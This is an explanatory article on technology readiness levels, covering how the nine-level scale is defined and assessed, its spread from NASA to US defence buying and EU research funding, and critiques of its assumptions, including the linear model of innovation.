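# Technology readiness levels: what the scale measures, where its critics say it fails, and what has been proposed instead

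## What a readiness level is and how one is assigned

A technology readiness level (TRL) is a rating from 1 to 9, based on the most demanding demonstration a technology has passed for a stated use. At level 1, researchers have observed a basic principle and published it. At level 9, the finished product has worked in real service. Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, devised the first version of the scale in 1974. Defence ministries, space agencies and research funders now use it to decide what to buy and fund.

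The scale is particularly suited to deciding whether to pay for the full design of a system that relies on an untried part. An engineer designing a satellite or an aircraft often wants a part that nobody has used before, or at least not in that way. If the part fails late in development, the rest of the system has to wait for it. The engineer's manager therefore wants to know, before paying for the design, what tests the part has passed and under what conditions.

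Agencies word the nine levels slightly differently. The table paraphrases, in plain language, the hardware definitions from the US Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023).

| Level | What developers have shown | What they tested | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A basic principle holds | Nothing yet | Published research |
| 2 | The principle has a possible, still speculative, use | Nothing yet | Analysis on paper |
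| 3 | The critical function works as predicted | Separate pieces, not yet joined | Laboratory |
| 4 | The basic pieces work together | A rough assembly, or breadboard | Laboratory |
| 5 | The pieces work together under realistic stress | A much more faithful breadboard | Relevant environment |
| 6 | A representative prototype works under realistic stress | A prototype near the final performance, weight and volume | Relevant environment |
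| 7 | A prototype works where the system will serve | A prototype at or near the planned system | Operational environment |
| 8 | The finished system meets its specification | The finished system | Formal tests under expected conditions |
| 9 | The finished system has succeeded on real missions | The finished system | Real operations |

Higher levels require a more complete test article and more realistic test conditions, but the two do not increase evenly. Between levels 4 and 5, the biggest change is in the conditions, because the breadboard is no longer tested in an ordinary laboratory setting. Between levels 5 and 6, the type of conditions stays the same, but the article changes from a breadboard to a prototype. Level 7 requires both a more complete article and more realistic conditions.

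A breadboard is a set of joined components that works like the final system but need not look like it. A relevant environment is a set of test conditions that reproduces the stresses of real use most important to the technology, and a good laboratory can often supply one. An operational environment is one in which the technology will actually be used, such as an aircraft in flight, a vehicle on rough ground or an orbit. Software has its own version of the nine levels. At level 6 a program has to handle realistic problems at full scale, and at level 7 it has to handle real users, heavy loads and imperfect communications.

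### One sensor, from level 1 to level 9

An invented example, a satellite sensor that maps methane leaks, illustrates the first three levels. The technology is at level 1 when physicists publish a finding that a certain crystal film changes its electrical resistance under infrared light of one wavelength. An engineer notices that methane absorbs light at that wavelength and writes a paper sketching an instrument that would detect methane from orbit by the missing light. The calculations are promising but nobody has built anything, so the idea is at level 2. The film reaches level 3 when a laboratory grows a few square millimetres of it, shines infrared light on it and finds that the response matches the engineer's prediction.

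For level 4, the team connects the film to a lens, an amplifier and a cooler, most of them borrowed from other equipment and spread across a bench, and detects methane in a glass cell. For level 5, it builds a tidier version, puts it in a vacuum chamber, varies the temperature, exposes it to radiation, and detects methane again. By level 6, the team has a prototype of roughly the right weight and size that measures methane under all the stresses it will face in orbit. The Department of Defense cautions that environmental qualification tests on space hardware, such as exposure to vacuum and extreme temperatures, are not the same as the demonstration that level 6 requires. To reach level 6, the sensor has to measure methane in the chamber as well as survive the conditions there.

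At level 7 the prototype operates in space, perhaps on a small test satellite. At level 8 the team has finished the flight instrument, mounted it on its own satellite and passed the formal tests. The instrument reaches level 9 after launch, once it has delivered methane maps in normal service. Real technologies often take many years to move up the scale. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified* traces the development of the chevron, a saw-toothed edge on a jet engine's nozzle that reduces noise. The chevron went from basic concept to commercial aircraft in about seven years, a pace that a NASA manager called "almost meteoric".

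The sensor's level 9 rating applies only to the design and use for which it was assigned. If a second team wanted the same instrument for a probe to Jupiter, where the radiation is far harsher, assessors would have to rate it again, probably well below 9, because nobody has shown that the film works there. A redesign also needs a new rating. NASA gives the example of the space shuttle's fuel cells, which had reached level 9. A major improvement to them would start at level 1, while the original design would stay at 9. The rating can also depend on the user. The Department of Defense rates the US military's trials of a helmet-mounted display with vehicle commanders and helicopter pilots at level 6. For foot soldiers, who carry their equipment through bad weather and combat, level 7 would require a test in those conditions.

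### How assessors arrive at the number

A technology readiness assessment is a formal review of the evidence that assigns readiness levels. US agencies follow a procedure that draws heavily on the *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020), which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, wrote with help from more than 180 experts. An assessment begins with a plan and a team, usually three to five specialists who know the field and do not work on the programme. Their independence is limited because the programme's manager normally assembles the team, gives it a first list of technologies to examine and supplies the test records.

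The team first decides which parts of the system need a rating. It looks for critical technology elements, which are components that are new or used in a new way and that the system depends on. On a methane satellite, the sensor would qualify, but an ordinary radio in an ordinary role would not, even though the satellite cannot work without it. GAO offers two sets of questions for borderline cases. The technical questions cover, for instance, whether the technology is new or modified, or whether the design requires more of it than it has ever delivered. The programme questions cover whether a poor understanding of the technology could seriously affect cost, schedule or performance. A technology goes on the list if the answer to at least one question in each set is yes.

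Past American lists included an electromagnetic catapult for aircraft carriers, a new propellant for howitzer shells and commercial speech-recognition software for a combat system. The definition includes "newly used" technologies because a product that works well in an office, as such software might, may fail in a tank. Listing too many technologies draws money away from those that most need work, but a team that lists too few may leave the weak part unexamined.

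Next the assessors define the relevant environment, which the Department of Defense considers perhaps the hardest part of the definitions to interpret. Its guidebook gives the example of a missile's guidance sensor. Motion almost always affects the sensor, so level 5 normally requires testing it on an aircraft or missile in flight, though a test from a tower overlooking a target might be adequate if motion made no difference. Level 6 calls for a demonstration on a prototype or surrogate missile. Developers have to show that the technology works across the whole range of intended uses, or show it for the important uses and extend the result to the others by accepted methods of analysis. For the methane sensor, the relevant environment plainly includes vacuum, temperature and radiation, but the assessors have to debate whether it also includes glare from bright cloud.

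The assessors then compare test records with the definitions and ask how the test conditions differed from real use, how the results compared with expectations and what went wrong. Often they can agree on a level. If the records don't contain enough evidence, they ask the programme manager for more. Occasionally they conclude that the tests were too unlike real use to support any rating. When a technology has done something that fits none of the definitions exactly, they judge which level is equivalent.

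The result is a report that gives a level for each element and the reasons for it. For the methane satellite, the levels might be 5 for the sensor, 8 for the cooler and 6 for the image-processing software. A manager who wants one figure for the whole satellite will by convention use the lowest, 5. The programme's managers check the facts and can record their disagreement. No standard sets how long a rating remains valid, but the Department of Defense reports that experts generally agree on between one and six months, depending on how fast the technology moves.

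### Decision gates

The ratings matter most at a decision gate, a review at which an organisation decides whether a project may enter its next and usually more expensive phase. Many organisations set a minimum level for each gate. GAO wants critical technologies to reach at least level 6, and preferably level 7, before a programme starts to develop the product. When a technology falls short, the manager can switch to a more mature alternative, talk to the users about relaxing the requirement, or keep working on the technology. Thresholds vary by agency. For US Energy Department projects, the reference page *Technology Readiness Assessment* gives a minimum of level 4 at the gate called critical decision 1 and level 7 at critical decision 2.

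The best-known gates are the three milestones of US weapons programmes. Milestone A starts the phase in which contractors mature the technology, milestone B commits the programme to full engineering development, and milestone C starts production. Technologies were customarily expected to reach level 4 by milestone A, level 6 by B and level 7 by C, and the Department of Defense's 2023 guidebook still gives levels 6 and 7 for B and C.

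Current law is looser than that mapping suggests. Until December 2024, the official who approved milestone B had to certify that the programme's technology had passed a demonstration in a relevant environment, or waive the requirement on national security grounds. Congress then removed both the certification and the waiver. Under the present text in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the official confirms that a list of factors "were considered", including the demonstration. As worded, the section would let an official consider the demonstration, find it lacking and still approve the programme. Congress amended the list again in December 2025 but did not change the technology factor, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *Major defense acquisition programs*, an entry in a legal database.

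The section does not mention any readiness level either. The phrase "relevant environment" would not single out level 6 in any case, since level 5 also requires one. Level 6 comes from the department's guidance, which is presented as advice, not binding policy. Practitioners still use it. *TMaF Overview* (2025), published eight months after Congress changed the law by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, gives level 6 as the minimum expected at milestone B. The rules may well change again, because the Pentagon began a wider overhaul of its buying system in November 2025, which Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026) calls "sweeping reforms".

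### What the number leaves out

A readiness level records the tests a technology has passed and does not estimate the work that remains. Two methane sensors could both be at level 6 even if any chip factory could make the film in one, while the film in the other comes from a single laboratory that throws away forty samples for every good one. The second sensor may need years more work than the first, but their ratings are identical because no definition on the scale covers whether anyone can manufacture the technology in quantity or at what price. The Department of Defense uses a separate scale of manufacturing readiness for those questions. According to GAO, a readiness assessment also does not assign a level of risk to a project or determine whether the project can meet its goals for cost, schedule or performance.

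People still use the number to predict the future. A funder budgets for "two more levels", or a manager sees a 6 and promises a delivery date. These predictions depend on different combinations of four assumptions. The first, *fixed order*, is that every technology passes through every level in sequence, without falling back. The second, *equal spacing*, is that each step up the scale is the same amount of progress. The third, *stationarity* (a term borrowed from statistics), is that what a level means and how long its steps take do not change over time or between settings. The fourth, *predictive validity*, is that a level assigned today corresponds to later outcomes such as delay or cost growth.

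## How the scale spread from NASA to weapons buying and research funding

NASA first used readiness levels to help its researchers and mission planners agree on whether a new technology was fit to fly, a narrower purpose than prediction. By 2001 the Pentagon was using them to help decide when to commit to a weapon, and by 2014 the European Union was using them to decide which research projects could compete for some of its grants. As the scale spread, the rules about who assigns a level and what follows from it changed much more than the short definitions of the levels, which changed only a little.

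### NASA and the handoff problem

In *From NASA to EU*, the philosopher of technology Mihály Héder (2017) traces the readiness scale to a proposal NASA planners made in 1969, when the agency was planning space stations to follow the Apollo programme. They proposed a technology review to establish whether a station could be built, similar to the flight readiness review NASA holds before a launch to check that the vehicle is fit to fly.

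NASA never built that station, but it had a related and more immediate problem. Its missions of the 1960s had produced a large stock of new technology that the managers of later missions wanted to use. Some NASA projects tried out new concepts and others adapted technology to the needs of a mission, but the handoff from one to the other too often failed. NASA's management compared the successes with the failures and found that in the successful cases, the researchers had brought the technology close to flight readiness before handing it off.

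Sadin's 1974 scale had seven levels, which NASA did not formally define until the end of the 1980s. The definitions come from *The NASA technology push towards future space mission systems*, a 1988 conference paper by Sadin, Povinelli and Rosen of NASA headquarters, which a journal published the following year. They were responding to "the differing perceptions of the researchers and the mission planners" about what counted as proof of readiness (quoted in Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, *Technology Readiness Levels at 40*, 2015). A researcher might call a thruster ready once it had fired on a test stand, while a planner with a crew to protect would want to see it fire in space.

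The "push" in the paper's title refers to a change of strategy. Until then, large missions had paid for whatever new technology they needed, which was known as programme pull. Sadin and his colleagues wanted NASA to develop some promising technologies before any mission required them. Héder reads this partly as a response to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, though the paper never mentions it. Because these technologies had no mission on which they could be proven, NASA needed another way to record their progress. The seven levels did this more precisely than the four labels they replaced, which were basic research, feasibility, development and demonstration.

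The top level of the seven-level scale was a system that had proved adequate in space. The scale came with instructions that most later users dropped. Electronic circuits could join a mission at level 5, after ground tests in simulated conditions, but a propulsion system needed at least level 6 and preferably level 7. NASA's basic technology programmes covered levels 1 to 4 and its more focused programmes covered levels 3 to 7. This overlap made a technology less likely to be abandoned between the two groups of programmes. The strict threshold for propulsion also gave NASA a new argument for a space station, which would provide a place to test technologies in space.

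John Mankins, also at NASA, added levels 8 and 9 for the finished system, and a 1991 NASA plan used all nine. In *Technology Readiness Levels*, Mankins (1995) then discussed each level, roughly estimated its cost and usually gave an example. His example for level 7 was the Mars Pathfinder rover, which served as a demonstration for later small rovers. Levels 1 and 2 cost NASA very little extra, because scientific research programmes bore the expense. Levels 4 and 5 would each probably cost several times as much as the level before. Level 8 was typically the most expensive, and level 9 cost less, roughly the price of a launch and thirty days of operations. Mankins did not expect every technology to go through levels 6 and 7, because he thought those demonstrations did more to give managers confidence than to advance research.

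### The Pentagon and the decision to commit

The scale spread to weapons buying through a debate over spending. In the late 1990s the Pentagon planned to raise its spending on new weapons to about $60 billion in fiscal year 2001, 40 per cent more than in 1997, and expected to develop them in half the usual time. Two senators asked GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, how the Pentagon could handle new technology better.

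GAO's *Best Practices* (1999) examined 23 technologies from six successful commercial firms and five weapons programmes. GAO asked the managers of each technology what readiness level it had reached when it entered product development. The answers ranged from 2 to 9, and the programmes that started with immature technologies had worse records on cost and delay.

GAO traced the difference largely to budgets and authority. Military laboratories seldom had the money to take a technology past level 5, so researchers had to get it into a weapons programme to have any hope of finishing it. Programme managers, who were competing for funds, wanted unique features and were inclined to accept it. Managers at Ford could refuse a technology, and the team developing a new Jaguar turned down a night-vision system that had reached level 8 because it cost too much. The Army manager of an anti-armour munition,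 by contrast, had to take technologies at levels 2 and 3.

GAO recommended that the department adopt "a disciplined and knowledge-based method" for judging maturity, such as readiness levels. It also recommended that key technologies reach the equivalent of level 7 before the department committed to a weapon's cost and schedule. Héder describes this as a rule never to buy anything below level 7, with levels 8 and 9 preferred, which is stricter than GAO's wording. GAO also wanted programme managers to have the power to reject immature technology. The department agreed with most of this but replied that its managers already had that power. GAO answered that fixed performance requirements often left them no choice.

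The Air Force Research Laboratory already regarded level 6 as an acceptable risk for starting a weapons programme and level 7 as acceptable for engineering development. GAO pressed for the whole Department of Defense to use the scale. The department formally endorsed it in 2001, in a memorandum from its deputy under secretary for science and technology. It published a deskbook on readiness assessment in 2003 and revised its guidance in 2005, 2009 and 2011. The 2023 guidebook replaced these earlier editions.

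The department adopted a weaker policy than GAO had proposed. From May 2003 it required a demonstration "in a relevant environment or, preferably in an operational environment", which made level 6 the minimum and level 7 a preference. GAO still recorded its recommendations as implemented. Congress had also told the department, in its defence law for fiscal year 2002, to identify every major programme that had entered development with immature key technology and to justify each case. In 2006 Congress went further by creating the milestone B certification, which it removed in 2024.

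Jack Taylor (2007), in *DoD Technology Readiness Assessment (TRA) Policy*, a briefing he gave as a Pentagon official, reported that no programme had yet received a waiver from the certification. He also acknowledged that most major programmes had historically passed milestone B with at least one immature technology. NASA's level 7 called for a demonstration in space, but the Pentagon, which buys ships and howitzers as well as satellites, had to substitute "operational environment". Assessors then had to decide what counted as operational, a difficulty NASA had mostly avoided. One of Taylor's examples was a proposed fast naval vessel based on the aluminium hull of a commercial ferry already in service. The ferry's years of carrying passengers might count as an operational environment, and so as level 7, or only as a relevant one. To decide, assessors would have to know how the Navy's loads,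 speeds and sea conditions compared with the ferry's.

Contractors that sold to the Pentagon had to learn the scale too, and other governments adopted it. Australia did so for defence after a 2003 review of military buying. Oil companies and infrastructure builders wrote their own versions.

### Europe and the decision to fund

The European Space Agency (ESA) took up the scale in the mid-2000s. ESA's *Technology Readiness Levels Handbook for Space Applications* (2008) followed NASA's version so closely that, as Héder notes, it reused NASA's drawing of the levels as a thermometer. In 2013 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 16290, a standard for space systems that gives three examples for every level and lists the documents an assessor should expect to see. ESA replaced its own definitions with the standard, while NASA kept its internal rules.

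The scale also entered EU research funding through space, first appearing in the space section of the 2010 work programme. It spread to other fields through a separate debate about industrial policy. In 2009 the European Commission named "key enabling technologies", such as nanotechnology, photonics and biotechnology, that it thought Europe's industry depended on. It then convened a high-level expert group drawn from large industries. According to Héder, many of these industries already used readiness levels, because ESA and military buyers required them to.

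In its 2011 final report, the group argued that Europe did well at basic research but brought too few results to market. It called this gap the valley of death and used readiness levels to describe it. It recommended that the Commission apply the scale throughout its research portfolio, so that the EU would pay for product development and demonstration as well as research.

Horizon 2020, the EU research programme that ran from 2014 to 2020, put much of this into practice. A call on paper-based electronics, for example, was for projects that started at level 3 and aimed for level 5. Many calls for industrial technology covered work on levels 5 to 7. The energy chapter set ranges of 4 to 6, 5 to 7 or 7 to 9 for different technologies. The chapters on health and on future and emerging technologies did not use the scale.

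A Pentagon manager whose technology fell short could keep testing it or choose another, but under these rules an applicant whose technology fell outside the range of a Horizon call might have no project to submit. Horizon Europe, which succeeded Horizon 2020 and runs until the end of 2027, kept the practice. Its "research and innovation actions" typically cover low to middle levels and its "innovation actions" higher ones. The European Innovation Council, which funds high-risk technology, divides its main schemes similarly, with Pathfinder for early work, Transition for the middle of the scale and Accelerator for technologies close to the market.

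### What Héder thinks Europe lost

Héder mainly argues that the scale lost detail and sophistication as it moved away from space engineering. Some of the loss is visible in the definitions. The table compares slightly shortened definitions of the upper levels from the two NASA versions and Horizon 2020.

| Level | NASA, 1989 | NASA, 1995 | Horizon 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Validation of a component or breadboard in simulated or real space | Validation of a component or breadboard in a relevant environment | Validation of a technology in a relevant environment |
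| 6 | Validation of a system in a simulated environment | Demonstration of a system or subsystem model or prototype in a relevant environment | Demonstration of a technology in a relevant environment |
| 7 | Validation of a system in space | Demonstration of a system prototype in space | Demonstration of a system prototype in an operational environment |
| 8 | No such level | Flight qualification of the finished system | Completion and qualification of the system |
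| 9 | No such level | Success of the finished system on real missions | Proof of the finished system in an operational environment, or competitive manufacturing for key enabling technologies |

Horizon 2020's definitions of levels 5 and 6 refer only to "technology", whereas NASA's refer to a breadboard at level 5 and a prototype at level 6. Applicants therefore have to tell the two levels apart by whether the technology has been validated or demonstrated.

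Short definitions do less harm when a handbook explains them and an outsider applies them. NASA, the Pentagon and their large contractors had handbooks and outside assessors. Héder found that the EU had introduced the scale into most fields without guidelines for assessment. Other bodies had already written guidelines for space and weapons, and to some extent for software, but he saw little sign that the Commission used even those. NASA's different thresholds for electronics and propulsion had also disappeared.

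Héder also thinks the EU misjudged costs. Mankins says the cost of each step multiplies between levels 3 and 8. A chief scientist at Boeing reported in 2008 that most of the company's projects reached level 6 before it had committed a tenth of their total funds. Yet under a Horizon 2020 scheme for taking technologies up to level 9, the EU expected to give each project €1 million to €2 million, about the same as projects that stopped at level 6 or 7. Héder estimates that the final levels actually cost more than ten times as much as the earlier work.

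Héder also points out that NASA ended enough of its basic technology projects every year to free 15 to 20 per cent of their budget for new ones. He takes this to mean that more than half would disappear within about five years. The EU's expert group set no expected rate of failure, and at one point it called the return on the demonstration stage "de-facto guaranteed". In response, Héder calculates how losses accumulate over the eight steps from level 1 to level 9. If a fraction *d* of technologies drops out at each step, the fraction that reaches level 9 is (1 − *d*)⁸. That is 66 per cent if 5 per cent drop out at each step, 43 per cent if 10 per cent do, and 17 per cent if 20 per cent do. Real rates would differ from step to step, but even modest losses compound, so a wide gap between research results and products need not mean that a research system is broken.

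The EU's ranges could also encourage handoffs at the wrong moment. If one grant ends at level 6 and another begins there, a second organisation may have to take over a half-developed technology without the first one's unwritten know-how. By contrast, NASA's 1991 plan generally had the same office carry a technology to level 7. This comparison may oversimplify NASA's practice. Tony Strazisar, a senior technologist in its aeronautics directorate, has said of the agency's work with industry and universities that "we transfer knowledge at all technology readiness levels", though sharing knowledge with a partner is easier than handing over all the development work.

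Héder adds that the scale fits some fields better than others. Conditions in space hardly change, whereas an encryption method once proven in use can become unsafe as computers get faster. The EU also treated progress to level 9 as a path "from idea to market", although a technology can work perfectly in service and still find no buyers.

He concludes that levels "will predictably become a source of confusion and a subject of abuse" in bids for EU money. A team at level 4 has a reason to claim level 5 if a grant is for projects starting there, and a team that has passed a scheme's upper limit has a reason to claim a lower level. Without agreed criteria, a reviewer would struggle to prove either claim wrong.

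Some parts of this case have stronger evidence than others. Anyone can check the loss of detail by comparing the documents, but Héder predicts the abuse without reporting any instance of it. He was writing in 2016 and 2017, when hardly any of the affected projects had finished, and he accepted that it was too early to tell whether the policy was doing good or harm. His cost figures come from spacecraft and aircraft, and he allows that costs may rise quite differently in other disciplines.

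### The case for a shared scale

Héder thinks a common scale could be useful if each discipline writes its own guidelines, especially in the EU, where engineers trained in different countries and companies lack a shared vocabulary. The European Association of Research and Technology Organisations had pointed to the need for such tailoring in 2014. Héder also values proper assessment because it requires developers to test and document their work at every level. That would be more scrutiny than most fields outside space and weapons are used to.

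Organisations that adopted the scale by choice give similar reasons. Olechowski and colleagues, who interviewed staff at seven organisations, including NASA, BP and Google, describe the levels as a standard language across departments. They found the scale particularly useful for planning when a research group should hand a technology to a project group, but they also found fifteen problems with it. According to Strazisar, the scale lets NASA explain to its partners "just how mature a particular technology is".

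These are good reasons to have a vocabulary, but they don't show that the ratings are accurate. Héder infers that the scale works well in defence and space from its wide adoption there and from a lack of critical papers. This is weak evidence, because the Pentagon's suppliers had little choice about adopting it. In *Technology Readiness Levels (TRL)*, the British innovation network KTN more cautiously advises that the scale is still at its best in complex engineering projects, such as aircraft or nuclear plants, that combine several partly developed technologies in one product, which is close to the job NASA designed it for.

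### The scale in 2026

The nine levels remain standard in American government. NASA updated its public introduction to them in June 2026 without changing the scale. The Pentagon issued a new edition of its assessment guidebook in February 2025.

GAO still uses the levels to judge Pentagon programmes, and it still finds some that start too early. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*, published in July 2026, reviewed 104 of the most expensive weapons programmes. GAO was particularly concerned about the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route meant to produce results within five years. Of the 40 programmes that entered this route between 2018 and 2025, 18 did so with immature technologies. Eight of those 18 were still on the route, and seven of the eight had technologies that needed further development.

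GAO recommended that the department either require mature technologies at the start of these programmes or develop the immature ones separately, which is much the same advice it gave in 1999. The department agreed again, and the recommendation is still listed as open. In 1999 GAO was mainly worried about cost and delay in conventional programmes. It now also wants the Pentagon to abandon "slow, linear development" and build weapons in repeated cycles, beginning with a basic version that soldiers can use. GAO thinks programmes need mature technology to work that way, and that any part that isn't ready should wait for a later cycle.

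### Companion scales

As more organisations adopted readiness levels, many found that a technology could score well and still fail to reach practical use. They usually kept the original scale and added another. Some of the added scales rate the connections between a system's parts, or the system as a whole, while others cover conditions outside the laboratory.

| Scale | Question that a technology readiness level leaves open |
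|---|---|
| Manufacturing readiness | Can a factory make it at the right cost, in the right quantity and on time? |
| Commercial readiness | Will customers buy it and investors finance it? |
| Human readiness | Is it ready for the people who will use it? |
| Requirements readiness | Does it meet an official need that has funding? |
| Transition confidence | Has a buyer committed to it? |
| Warfighter readiness | Are soldiers willing and able to adopt it? |
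| Open-source readiness | Is it open enough for others to build on? |

The Australian Renewable Energy Agency published the commercial readiness index in 2014 for renewable technologies such as solar and wind power. A technology can reach readiness level 9 with a single working plant while banks still consider it risky, so the index has six levels of its own that track how the technology is financed. The first level, an untested commercial proposition, overlaps with readiness levels 2 to 8. At the second, a commercial trial, funding still comes from governments or from investors willing to lose their money. At the middle levels, the technology relies on riskier forms of lending and public subsidy. At the sixth, lenders know its performance so well that risk is no longer a major factor in their decisions. The expert group in Brussels had expected commercial partners to settle such questions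 when they designed their projects.

Three of the Pentagon's newer scales, which cover requirements, transition and warfighter readiness, were a response to similar disappointments. By the end of 2022, an office that funds energy technology for the military had noticed that projects with high technology and manufacturing readiness levels could still lack a funded requirement or prove impractical in the field, according to an article in Defense Acquisition (2025). The office developed the three scales with MITRE.

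Human readiness levels became an official Pentagon standard in August 2025. Officials said in *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025) that the Department of Defense had never had a comparable way to judge whether a technology was ready for people. In 2026, Alessia Romani and colleagues proposed open-source readiness for hardware with designs that anyone may copy, and tried it on a project that recycles plastic for 3D printing.

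The extra scales help answer real questions, but they also give managers more ratings to collect and reconcile. MITRE's *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026), a guide for teams trying to move technology into military use, includes five scales to fill in, one of which is the original. MITRE has announced a sixth, for software.

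## Whether technologies develop in a fixed order

The original scale and its companions list their levels from lowest to highest, and people easily read such a list as the order in which a technology must develop. A manager who says that a sensor "has three levels to go" assumes this fixed order, and critics often have that assumption in mind when they call the scale linear.

El-Khoury and Kenley (2014), in *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models*, divide the assumption of a fixed order into two conditions. The scale is *complete* if every technology has a defined level at every moment and goes through all eight transitions between level 1 and level 9. A technology that jumped from level 4 to level 6 would break this condition. The scale is *monotonic* if every technology makes those transitions in the same ascending order, which would not hold if one returned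 from level 7 to level 4.

### What depends on the two conditions

If both conditions hold, a technology at level 2 still faces seven transitions. By level 6 it faces only three, all of which were among the seven. Write *X*ₖ for the time a technology takes to get from level *k* to the next level, and *T*ₖ for all the time it still needs at level *k*. Then

*T*₂ = *X*₂ + *X*₃ + *X*₄ + *X*₅ + *T*₆,

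so *T*₂ can't be smaller than *T*₆. This gives managers a reason to prefer higher levels even if they know nothing about how hard each step is. El-Khoury and Kenley treat it as the theoretical basis for GAO's advice in 1999 to wait for level 7 before committing to a weapon. The argument only compares a technology with its own earlier state, however. It doesn't show that one technology at level 6 is closer to service than a different one at level 2.

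El-Khoury and Kenley also looked for the effect in data on NASA's aeronautical technologies. The standard deviation of the remaining development time was more than ten years for technologies at level 5 and 5.6 years for those at level 6, which they read as support for GAO. But only twelve technologies in the data had reached level 9, and one of them, the tiltrotor used in the V-22 Osprey aircraft, had taken 22 years to get from level 5 to level 6. Without the tiltrotor, the published figures give a standard deviation of about four and a half years at both levels.

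These data could not reveal a broken order, because they contain exactly one duration for each transition. If a team went back to the laboratory and repeated two levels, the record would show only a slow transition. El-Khoury and Kenley did find three transitions with a duration of zero, which might mean that a single test had satisfied two levels. They reasoned that no phase can finish instantly, and they also needed to remove the zeros to take logarithms, so they moved a fifth of the previous transition's time into each empty one. The adjustment may be harmless for estimating times, but it assumes that the technologies went through each level separately in the three cases where they might not have.

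Skipping a level often does little damage. A flight test can make a chamber test unnecessary, and the only error is in the manager's count of the steps left. Going back is more serious. Suppose that an engine prototype at level 7 faces its formal tests for level 8, and that with probability *p* it fails so badly that the team has to redesign it at level 4. The new design needs three steps to get back to level 7 before the team can try again. If *E* is the average number of steps from level 7 to level 8, then

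*E* = 1 + *p*(3 + *E*), which gives *E* = (1 + 3*p*)/(1 − *p*).

*E* is 1 with no chance of failure, about 2.3 with a one-in-four chance, and 5 with an even chance, although the manager sees one level to go in each case. In this example a technology at level 7 is still three steps ahead of one at level 4, so the ranking remains useful, but the count of levels is misleading.

### The case against a fixed order

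Critics of the scale borrow much of their argument from an older dispute about the linear model of innovation, in which science leads to an application and the application leads to a product. The argument has three premises:

1. The readiness scale copies the linear model.
2. Real development loops back on itself.
3. A sequence of levels therefore misdescribes how technologies develop.

The claim that the scale copies the linear model has reasonable support. Héder points out that NASA's four earlier labels, from basic research to demonstration, were already the stages of a linear process, and that the readiness levels kept that linear structure. The resemblance is closest at levels 1 and 2, where a published principle comes before a possible use. It is weaker at the top, because the linear model ends with sales and the scale ends with successful operation.

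The classic criticism of the linear model is *An Overview of Innovation* (1986), by the engineer Stephen Kline and the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg. They describe the model as running one way, from research through development and production to marketing. They object that it has no feedback, although developers learn mostly from shortcomings and failures. They also object that it starts with research, when most innovation begins with a design and engineers work mainly from what they already know. In one tabulation of successful innovations that they cite, almost three-quarters began with a perceived market need and a quarter with a technical opportunity.

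Their alternative, the chain-linked model, has five paths. The first and central one runs from a design through development and production to marketing. The second is feedback, in which test results and users' complaints send the team back to an earlier stage or into a new round of design. Boeing's 707 beat a rival airliner partly because Boeing quickly corrected its initial misjudgements about size and range. The third path connects science to every stage. Engineers who want a car engine to burn a leaner mixture first consider devices they already know, then try colleagues, the literature and outside experts. They should start new research only if all of these fail. The fourth path runs directly from science to products, as occasionally happens when a discovery leads to a radical product. The fifth runs from products to science, as when the microscope made Louis Pasteur's work possible.

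Kline and Rosenberg's plainest example of practice before theory is the bicycle. A century after its invention, an expert in dynamics tried to analyse the stability of a bicycle with a rider and failed, though manufacturers had been improving the machine all that time. Edgerton (2008), in *Invention*, a chapter from a history of technology, adds that people flew before aeronautical engineering existed and took photographs long before anyone had a theory of the photographic process. He also says that solid-state devices existed before solid-state physics, but Kline and Rosenberg list semiconductors among the rare innovations that began with research.

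These cases count against the linear model more than against the readiness scale. Level 1 requires only an observed principle, not a theory, so an assessor could rate the bicycle at level 9 without asking whether anyone could explain how it works.

It is harder to fit the scale to cases in which engineers working on a practical system had to go back to the kind of research it places at the bottom. While Thomas Edison was building his electric lighting system, he had to pay a mathematician to analyse the parallel circuit, despite his contempt for mathematicians. Ludwig Prandtl, working on the flow of air over wings, had to invent a method that later grew into a branch of mathematics. The makers of steam turbines and jet engines kept reaching the limits of their metals, which led to research on new materials.

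A technology can also keep developing long after it reaches level 9, the top of the scale. Power stations burned seven pounds of coal to generate a kilowatt-hour in 1910 and less than nine-tenths of a pound in the 1960s. Kline and Rosenberg attribute this to many small improvements, such as better boilers and alloys that could withstand higher temperatures. Coal power would have been at level 9 throughout. Assessors could record such progress on the scale only by treating each improved component as a new technology.

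The examples show that loops happen, but Kline and Rosenberg do not estimate how often. They also exclude military innovation, one of the scale's main uses, because they say it has "certain distinctly different characteristics". Several of their cases, including the jet engine, nevertheless depended considerably on military funding, so the exclusion is only partial.

### Whether anyone believed the linear model

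Rosenberg wrote in 1991 that "everyone knows that the linear model of innovation is dead" (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2022). David Edgerton doubts that the model ever had much support among scholars. In *The hosepipe and other revolutionary icons* (2007), he says that "no academic would be seen dead advocating" it and that most scholars define themselves against it. But he thinks popular histories of innovation have absorbed the model, because they concentrate on the few technologies in which university research played a part.

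Benoît Godin, a historian of science policy, partly agrees. In *The Making of Science, Technology and Innovation Policy* (2009), he says that few people, officials included, really believed in the linear model. But he rejects the idea that its opponents made it up. He traces it to W. Rupert Maclaurin, an economic historian at MIT in the 1940s, whereas many writers credit *Science: The Endless Frontier*, Vannevar Bush's 1945 report on American science policy. Godin's *The Linear model of innovation* (2006) argues that three scientific communities built the model in three steps, and that statistics are a main reason it has survived. In their statistics, governments sorted research into basic research, applied research and development, and these categories kept the sequence in use.

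At least one important funder also put the sequence in writing. In an early annual report, quoted in Works in Progress' *Innovation is not linear*, the US National Science Foundation listed basic research, applied research and development, and then stated that "each of the successive stages depends upon the preceding". This makes it harder to call the linear model a straw man, though it doesn't refute Edgerton, who was talking about academics.

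For the readiness scale, whether people act on the model matters more than who believed it. Godin's point about statistics suggests how people might act on it without believing it. Once a funder's forms and budgets use a set of stages, applicants have to describe their work in those stages.

Dropping the stages also has drawbacks. Millstone (2022), in *Technology Assessment Policies*, argues that the circular models that replaced linear ones are too complicated and give policymakers even less guidance, because they have no obvious starting point and imply that nobody can change anything without changing everything. Some of this criticism also applies to the chain-linked model. It describes engineers' work more accurately than the linear model does, but an official could not easily use its five paths to decide whether a sensor is ready for a satellite.

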